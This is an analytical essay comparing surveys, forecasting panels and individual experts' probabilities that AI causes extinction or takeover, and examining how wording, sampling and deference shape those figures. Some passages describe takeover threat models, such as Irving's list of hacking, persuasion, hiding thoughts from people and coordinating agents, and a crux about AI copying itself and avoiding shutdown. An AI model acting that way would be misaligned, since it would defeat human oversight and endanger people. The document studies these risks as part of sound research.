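- The general wording asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
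- The control wording replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The dated wording is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

None of the three mentions HLMI, general AI or superintelligence. The general wording covers AI of any kind and has no deadline, and respondents don't have to assume that anyone builds a particular machine.

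In 2023 the median answer was 5% for both the general and dated wordings, and 10% for the control wording. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered each wording, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but they were assigned at random, so the control group is unlikely to have been far more worried by chance. A plausible explanation is that the control wording gave people a particular story to imagine, which made extinction seem more likely.

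For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general wording, and a mean of 18.2% for all three wordings together, from 1,489 answers. If about half of the respondents received the general wording, as in 2023, those who received the control or dated wording must have averaged about 18.1%, which is almost the same as for the general wording. The control and dated wordings could still differ from each other, for example with means of 21% and 15%.

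In 2023 the median answer to both the HLMI question and the general one was 5%, so the typical respondent gave no higher risk for a machine that outperforms everyone at everything than for AI in general. The HLMI question might have produced a higher figure, because it assumes that the machine exists and accepts any "extremely bad" outcome. Perhaps most researchers thought HLMI would arrive eventually, so assuming it changed little. Or perhaps people who feel that a disaster is unlikely but possible tend to write "5%" whatever the question is. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

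For the general wording, the median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so worry grew much less than the doubled median suggests. Round numbers probably explain much of the difference. When many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, the median jumps to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above. The share was already close to half in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents that year, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings combined, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

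Each of these percentages covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how respondents divided their answers between the two, but it sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, since several people wrote in to mention other disasters. If extinction made up a third of the 18.3% mean, the chance of survival would be about 94%.

### What a change of wording can do

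The wording has a far greater effect on dates. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2042. Portfolio reports that others, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The survey team is unsure why the gap is so large, and different definitions may explain part of it. Either way, a researcher who would answer 2042 to one question and 2098 to the other doesn't have one settled picture of the machines whose risks she is estimating.

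In another experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, this group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of six full orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

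AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant such small probabilities. Someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many people wrote 10% or more. AI Impacts also knows of only one case where the effect has appeared. If thinking about rare events made people give tiny numbers, the respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines should have given the lowest figures, but theirs were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. These are good reasons not to divide every survey result by a million. But a percentage that can change so much with the examples given can't support fine comparisons, such as one between 5% for HLMI and 5% for AI in general.

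Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed extinction, and reports the complaint that speculative disasters draw attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and harm to workers. A question that names an outcome does invite people to take it seriously. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes.

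Some critics say that such probabilities have no sound basis. AI Impacts describes its numbers as rough estimates, useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Who answers

Surveys can also mislead because worried people are more likely to reply. To try to prevent this, AI Impacts described the topic of its 2023 survey only as the future of AI progress and paid participants $50. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. About 15% replied, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over a question about extinction.

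The best evidence against a large influx of activists is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents called these effects a particular interest. Activists could therefore be overrepresented without much influence on the median.

This check cannot detect every bias. People who ignored the invitation might differ from those who responded in ways unrelated to activism, and the response rate fell to 10% in 2024. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that expert surveys may attract researchers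 who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such researchers might expect powerful machines sooner, but it is harder to guess whether they would fear them more or less.

A much less careful sample shows how selection can affect estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a public discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a version of AI Impacts' general question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Besides choosing to attend, they answered more than two years after the researchers, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw a slightly different question that referred to "unimpeded" AI development. It is unknown how much each difference contributed to the gap.

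Researchers have also put the general question to AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers of about 10% from 241 language models, built by 33 developers and asked five times each. This matches the human median in 2024, but it is much weaker evidence than 241 independent estimates would be. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include news reports about these surveys, so their answers may repeat what people have said about the risk.

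### A much lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that sound more alarming but describe a far smaller disaster. The study, led by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method. In late 2025, 272 experts gave anonymous estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading one another's reasons.

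The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI, including false information, unemployment, environmental harm, weapons and misaligned systems. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to institutions. The mean probability was at least 10% for 18 risks. In the published list of the five most severe risks, the highest probability was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and copying itself. With reasonable precautions, five risks still exceeded 10%.

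A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a severe hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage. An expert who gave 20% might have been thinking of a financial crash in which nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their thresholds may not be equally bad. For instance, a lock-in of authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

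Combining the 18 risks would also be wrong, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Turning 18 risks of 10% each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe would assume that the risks are independent. In its announcement, MIT Sloan (2026) says the researchers advise against any single total.

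The study covers AI of any kind and looks only five years ahead. Its estimates therefore put no useful limit on the risk from superintelligence, which many of the experts may expect later than 2030. Governments can use them to decide which harms to prepare for soon. The 21.5% isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 18.3%, because the first figure is for a very bad year and the second is for the end of human control.

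### Forecasters and experts

Forecasting panels usually answer narrower questions with firm dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

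These numbers are lower than AI Impacts' partly because they exclude disempowerment and the forecast ends in 2100. Answers also varied enormously around both medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. The tournament asked about AI of any kind, so a low answer could mean that the participant expected superintelligence to be safe or didn't expect it to arrive by 2100. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT's release.

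The persuasion had failed, so the institute tried a smaller and more intensive exercise, which it published in 2024 as an adversarial collaboration. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical of it, to work out why they disagreed. Neither side moved much toward the other. The concerned participants ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12%.

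The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Even a top crux could be expected to narrow the roughly twenty-point gap between the sides by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future, so no test before 2030 would resolve much of it.

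The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes cover more than existential catastrophe, so some of the agreement comes from the broader definition. But the result suggests that many sceptics accepted that AI could do enormous harm and doubted only that it would happen this century. Their estimates for 2100 may therefore reflect their views on timing more than how dangerous they think superintelligence would be. The participants were also very few and chosen because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent expert opinion in general.

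### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent work comes closest to asking one group about two kinds of AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which the panel considered AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths, about 800 times the number in the Delphi study's definition.

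The forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, machines at least match the best person in each field. That is more than ordinary general AI but not quite superintelligence, which would have to surpass the best people by a wide margin. The slow scenario describes a useful assistant that falls short of general AI. The table therefore leaves out ordinary general AI.

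The two scenarios also describe AI only in 2030. If progress is slow until then, someone could still build superintelligence in 2045, and the 2% risk by 2100 has to include that possibility. The fivefold difference for 2100 may therefore understate the effect of more capable machines, but it may also overstate it, because part of the difference comes from how early those machines arrive. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress was dangerous because it gave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

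The estimated risk by 2030 is about twelve times higher with rapid progress. Later inventions mostly don't complicate this comparison, because the scenarios specify what AI can do by then. But a forecast that ends in 2030 leaves the new systems hardly any time to do harm, and differences between such small probabilities depend heavily on how carefully people think about rare events.

The panel also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts this risk at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated these shares for each person rather than by comparing two medians.

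The chance of human survival is harder to infer from the answers. Any sudden extinction would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, so under rapid progress the median expert should give humanity at least a 90% chance of avoiding one by 2100. A slow extinction might never meet that threshold. If AI gradually took over the economy and the population shrank by 1% a year, for example, losses over any five years would stay below 10% until nobody was left. The question also doesn't cover a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive.

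The forecasts depend even more on the size of the disaster than on the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For the 10% threshold by the same date, the experts gave 1% or 5%, depending on the scenario. The public gave only a 35% chance of the smaller event.

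Combining the scenarios into one overall risk requires a probability for each. LEAP asked experts what share of panel members would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best, as readers noted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An earlier LEAP report presented the answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the institute corrected this after criticism. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still expect some colleagues to disagree, and so give a figure well above zero. Multiplying the 10% catastrophe estimate by 23% would treat a guess about colleagues' opinions as the probability of rapid progress.

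### Studies that name both kinds of AI

Two smaller surveys have asked about very capable machines, but neither obtained risk estimates for both general AI and superintelligence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". Such a system would be far more able than a capable person, and some people would call it superintelligent. Field asked the experts whether they agreed with statements and did not ask them for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

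Field found that the least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. AI Impacts found no such pattern in its medians, perhaps because it asked for a probability and asked about a more general kind of interest. Field's sample can't settle the matter, because only 10% of the people he contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, whose members would naturally know the vocabulary of safety research and share its concerns.

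The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the survey defined AGI and superintelligence separately. About 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and 6% thought superintelligence did. But the questions about danger concerned AI as a whole or systems that improve themselves. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These percentages can't be read as probabilities of disaster, because a respondent who considered a 5% chance of disaster a major risk could still have answered "very plausible". The survey was small and took place during weeks of heavy news coverage of AI dangers.

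None of these studies asked the same people to estimate the risk of the same outcome by the same date, once assuming general AI and once assuming superintelligence. The LEAP panel, which used slow and rapid scenarios, came closest. The last column of the table shows how each study dealt with superintelligence.

| Study and year of the answers | AI asked about | Outcome and period | Main result | Does it ask about superintelligence? |
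|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI at the level of a typical person | Existential catastrophe, long run | Mean 18% | Yes, about its arrival but not its risk |
| AI Impacts, HLMI question, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | "Extremely bad" outcome, long run | Median 5% | No |
| AI Impacts, general wording, 2024 | Any kind | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Mean 18.3%, median 10% | No |
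| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Any kind | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.4% (superforecasters) | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, published 2024 | Any kind | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptical) | No |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Any kind, in 24 risk categories | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar, by late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 risks | No |
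| Field, published 2025 | AI better than the best scientists at research | None, agreement with statements only | 77% want researchers to be concerned | Not by name, but its "AGI" comes close |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI after slow or rapid progress to 2030 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Median expert 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) | Not by name, but the rapid scenario comes close |
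| Cybernews, as reported by Playtech, 2026 | AGI, superintelligence and self-improving AI | Major risk from self-improving AI within five years | 30% find it very plausible | Yes, about its arrival but not its risk |

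## The figures individual experts give, and how they reach them

Experts who publish their own estimates choose their own definitions and deadlines, whereas survey respondents have to accept the survey's. This makes the experts' figures harder to compare, but a few of them explain how they reached theirs. These explanations can show whether an expert's estimate depends on the kind of AI.

The table covers ten well-known people. Some have given several figures for different things, and those have separate rows.

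| Expert | Figure | System | Outcome | Condition | Horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Superintelligence | Everyone dies | Not stated | Not stated | Oct 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI, kind not stated | All humans killed | Not stated | Ten years | Sept 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, own view | Above 50% | Not stated | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | June 2024 |
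| Geoffrey Hinton, after weighing others' views | 10–20% | Not stated | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | June 2024, Aug 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | Human-level AI | "Catastrophic" | None | Human-level AI within ten years | July 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | AI that people build, or its successors | AI takeover | None | Not stated | Apr 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | AI that makes human labour obsolete | Future irreversibly ruined | Somebody builds it | Ten years after that | Apr 2023 |
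| Paul Christiano | About 50% | Not stated | AI takeover | Fastest, easiest development | Not stated | Nov 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Superintelligence | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | About 100 years | Reported Sept 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Superintelligence | Everyone dies | Somebody builds it with roughly current methods | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | AI, kind not stated | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Sept 2025 |
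| Toby Ord | About 10% | Unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe | None | About 100 years | 2020 |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI, kind not stated | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Apr 2024 |

Yampolskiy's figure is about ten thousand times LeCun's. Few rows in the table are complete, and nobody listed gives separate figures for general AI and superintelligence.

### Irving and Hubinger

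Irving has explained that his 50% is the middle of a wide range, not a claim that the odds are exactly even. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report, quotes him as saying that some years ago he could only place the risk between 10% and 90%. He later decided that it was honest to give the midpoint. He doesn't expect his estimate to leave that range until humanity has either survived or died out.

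Irving's midpoint depends entirely on the two ends of his range. If he had started from 1% to 90%, the midpoint would have been 45.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives more influence to very small probabilities, would have produced 23% from the same range. With his range of 10% to 90%, both methods give 50%, because the two ends are equally far from 50%. His figure therefore reflects that he finds neither optimism nor pessimism convincing. It contains little information about the machines beyond his reasons for ruling out anything below 10%.

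Some of those reasons appear in his essay. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, so that it could take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, so that it could get people to act for it
- concealing its thoughts from people, which he says is increasingly common in the latest models
- planning and coordination between AI agents, which would multiply their effect

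He adds that companies deliberately train their systems in abilities very close to these. A system could have all four skills on the list without outdoing people at physics or medicine, and so fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But the list doesn't specify how much of each skill is enough. Millions of people can hack or persuade about as well as a capable professional, and none of them could destroy humanity. We can't tell from the list alone whether many coordinated copies of a system with human-level skills could.

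His estimate also depends on the motives of AI systems and what people do about them, not just on skill. In 2024 he called alignment a solvable problem on which researchers were making slow progress, according to TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*. Someone who holds that view is partly forecasting whether alignment research will succeed before capabilities research produces superintelligence, and could lower the estimate a great deal if they expected it to arrive later.

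The kind of AI matters more in Hubinger's reasoning, because he mainly fears a superintelligence that AI systems build themselves. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he worries that companies will hand AI development over entirely to AI systems, and that progress might then become too fast for people to oversee. Most of his "above 10%" therefore seems to come from superintelligence. If he saw, for example, a 40% chance that this process would produce superintelligence within the decade, his estimate of the risk given superintelligence would be above 25%.

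### Christiano's separate estimates

Paul Christiano's figures are the most detailed in the table. In April 2023 he published his probabilities for three bad outcomes and the parts that make them up. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows them as diagrams.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from smarter systems that those build |
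| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other causes such as a permanent dystopia |

By "powerful" he meant AI that could make human labour obsolete. Around the same time, he said on a podcast that there might be a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after human-level AI, and a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die (Fortune, 2023). The 50% figure made headlines. It is close to the 46% in his list, which includes futures where people live on under a dystopia. His list implies at least an 80% chance that humanity survives the first ten years, because extinction can't happen unless most people die. Subtracting the 50% from 100% would therefore understate the chance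 of survival he gave.

The split of the 22% estimate comes closest to separate estimates for two kinds of machine. The 22% consists of a 15% chance that the first systems people build take over, and a 7% chance that they don't but build something smarter that later does. The first systems don't take over in 85% of futures, so the risk from their successors in those futures is 7/85, or about 8%. That is lower than the 15% risk from the first systems, even though the successors are smarter.

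People who have kept control of the first AI systems have probably found that alignment is manageable, and they would also have capable AI to help them with the next generation. Christiano's estimates therefore don't show that he thought greater intelligence made AI safer. His 15% covers everything that happens before machines make human thinking obsolete, and some systems could be superhuman in many fields by then, so his division doesn't match the line between general AI and superintelligence either. He also expected a less abrupt change than Yudkowsky does once AI reaches human level, according to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* A slower change leaves people more time to prepare for later systems.

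His estimates depended much more on what people do. In the discussion of his list, he guessed that the 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover, and that the risk would be perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever did. He doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning, since companies would take some precautions anyway because they want products that work.

In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano gives roughly even odds, assuming the fastest and easiest development. That is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort. His timing has clearly changed. He now sees a high risk of takeover within three years, and expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says he has no quantitative model or comparable past events from which to calculate it.

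Christiano had already warned about AI in September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In a statement quoted by Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", mainly because AI might soon automate AI research. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that he forecast full automation in anywhere from several months to several years. He thought six months of automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented.

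In the September statement, Christiano also writes that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. "Expects" presumably means that he thinks this loss of control is more likely than not, which would put his estimate well above the 15% he gave in 2023 for systems that people build. But the two statements differ in their assumptions as well as in the kind of AI they cover. The 2023 figure allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover, while the 2026 claim assumes that alignment methods have not improved enough.

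In a podcast that November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If all the full-speed risk came through superintelligence, the risk given its arrival would have to be above 30%. Using his coin flip for the risk given arrival makes the full-speed risk 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%, which fits "significantly above 10%". He did not do this calculation, but his statements are at least consistent with a much higher risk in futures where superintelligence arrives quickly.

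### Bengio's missing step

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in July 2023 that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

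Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so Bengio may have included a third input, the chance that such an attack ends in catastrophe. An attack at scale might fail, or might do terrible damage from which humanity recovers. If the second input was just above 50%, a third of slightly under 80% would bring the total down to 20%. If the second was 60%, the third would have to be about 67%. Bengio may also have rounded, since he gave the figure as "around, like" 20%.

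If all the danger in his estimate depends on human-level AI arriving within the decade, the estimate implies a 40% risk if it does arrive, twice the published figure. That 40% is for human-level AI, yet it is higher than many people's estimates for superintelligence. It includes the risk from people misusing the technology as well as from AI acting against people.

Bengio's figure is now more than three years old, and it combines a forecast of AI progress with a judgement of danger. Someone who kept his 40% for the danger but raised the chance of human-level AI from 50% to 80% would get an overall risk of 32% instead of 20%. A newer figure from him would therefore be hard to interpret unless he also gave the new inputs.

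### Hinton and the opinions of others

In June 2024 Hinton said that he would put the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to take account of people who are less worried. Scribner reports that he gave the same range in August 2026. In a recent BBC interview, he called 10% "not unreasonable".

Hinton hasn't explained his weighting in these remarks, but a weighted average can illustrate it. Suppose his own estimate is 50% and he takes everyone else's to be 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. He would reach 15% by giving his own estimate a weight of about 22%. If he took the others' estimate to be 10%, the weight on his own would be only about 12%.

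Deferring to others is sensible when deciding how to act, since other informed people may have noticed something one missed. But it causes problems for readers who collect figures from many experts, because they may count the same opinions repeatedly. If two experts whose own views are 50% and 2% each move halfway toward their average of 26%, they will publish 38% and 14%. The average is unchanged, but their disagreement looks half its real size. Hinton's figure above 50% is therefore the better one for a reader who wants independent judgements, while 10–20% is better for a reader who wants to know what Hinton would bet on.

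### The highest and lowest figures

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, advises developers to build narrow tools for particular problems and not to build general superintelligence. His well-known 99.99% estimate of the risk of disaster applies only to general superintelligence. It is easier to understand as the risk if somebody builds such a system than as an unconditional forecast, which would leave only a one in ten thousand chance for all the ways of avoiding disaster, including the possibility that people take his advice.

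If Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% is an overall risk, he must be more than 95% sure both that somebody will build superintelligence and that it would kill everyone. His book with Soares argues only for the second. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview published by Mounk, Soares calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome", which is a weaker claim than the book's title. He defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, without Bostrom's requirement of a wide margin. Bensinger and colleagues write that researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

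LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has said the risk is lower than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Scribner reports that LeCun now calls any estimate a wild guess, but still considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He does not specify in either comparison whether he means general or superintelligent AI.

Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, gives a low estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview published by Mounk, he compares the possibility to aliens landing tomorrow. His estimate doesn't depend on doubting AI's abilities, since he has argued that general AI may already exist. For someone with his views, moving from narrow to general AI barely changes the estimate.

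Another businessman, Craig Kaplan, puts the risk at 10% now but thinks that some kinds of superintelligence would reduce it. He says that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence would bring it below 1%, and that networks of these systems could bring it below 0.01% because they could check one another faster than people can think. Shapira debated him in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* and was not convinced. Kaplan owns the website superintelligence.com and promotes these designs, so he has an interest in the answer. His thousandfold reduction would also require the systems to make largely unrelated errors.

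### Five reasons for changing a figure

These cases contain five kinds of adjustment. Each row of the table compares two figures or judgements from one person.

| What changes | Person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Craig Kaplan, 2026 | 10% on the present course, below 0.01% with networks of personal superintelligence |
| Outcome | Christiano, 2023 | 46% for a ruined future, 20% for the death of most people |
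| Horizon | Christiano, 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% over one year, "high" over three |
| Expected human response | Christiano, 2023 | 15% with realistic efforts to prevent a takeover by systems that people build, about 50% with none |
| Deference to others | Hinton, 2024 | Above 50% on his own view, 10–20% after weighing others' |

An expert's estimate can show that superintelligence and general AI call for different figures only if it changes because the kind of system changes. Other factors can change an estimate just as much. Christiano's estimate more than triples when he goes from a world that tries to prevent takeover to one that doesn't, with the same technology in both.

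Two estimates often differ in several ways at once. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put the risk of doom at about 12% and the risk of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The second figure covers a narrower outcome and an earlier deadline, yet it is at least three quarters of the first. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of a ruined future at 46%, and the death of most people within ten years made up at most 20 of those 46 percentage points, or 43% of the total. Comparing only the two men's totals would not show this difference. A commenter on Christiano's list cited it to argue that Buterin was too confident that doom would mean early extinction.

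Amodei's 25% is harder to interpret because "really, really badly" has no definite threshold and Scribner reports his estimate as 10–25%. A fall from 25% to 10% could mean that he had become more hopeful or that he was thinking of a worse outcome.

### Whether the figures have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on experts' estimates. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

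Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the answer by around 20%, which is tolerable. Nobody has comparable records for extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's results vary widely with the choice of comparison.

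A forecaster with a reliable theory could do without past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly in this way, because an asteroid is a purely physical system. There is no comparably reliable theory of what AI companies, governments and future machines will do, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that expressing this judgement as a percentage gives it undeserved authority. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before worrying about the number.

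Their concern is with governments, which would have to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to people who could reasonably reject the estimate. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP forecasting panel and values its work.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making people state exactly what would happen and by when, then waiting to see. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, argues that this can't work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to check the result. He suspects that exchanging P(doom) estimates may be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI.

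Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to get around this problem by having AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upward. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Whether the smaller disasters happen will show how accurate the forecasts are. But a good record would be based on AI that exists now or soon will, and it might not carry over to superintelligence if that could cause harm in entirely new ways. Evidence about the lower risk estimate, for general AI, will therefore accumulate much faster than evidence about the higher one, for superintelligence.

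The philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and so tell us little about the world. She also suspects that wishes and marketing influence some of them. But part of the spread comes from forecasts covering different periods. One group in the article gives a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200, and another gives a 2.1% chance that it will kill at least a tenth of the population by 2100. The first forecast allows an extra century, so the two groups may disagree less than the percentages suggest.

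### Deciding without a reliable number

A government that distrusts every estimate still has to decide whether to let companies build superintelligence. If it allows this, it is treating the risk as acceptable, even if no one gives a percentage. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives a rule familiar from aviation and other dangerous work: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

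The rule often makes precision unnecessary. Suppose that a safety measure would do as much harm as a million deaths, counting all its costs, and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, the measure is worthwhile if

0.1 × risk × 8.2 billion > 1 million,

which is true when the risk is above about 0.12%. Irving and Ord would both support the measure, although their figures differ by a factor of five. LeCun would oppose it. The government would need to judge only which side of 0.12% the risk is on, a much easier task than choosing between 10% and 50%.

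Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this makes it too easy to justify almost anything. An invented 1% risk of alien invasion would also meet the threshold. People can use Price's rule to decide which dangers deserve attention, but they still need reasons to think that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it. The rule therefore supports the use of rough estimates, but not any particular figure in the table.

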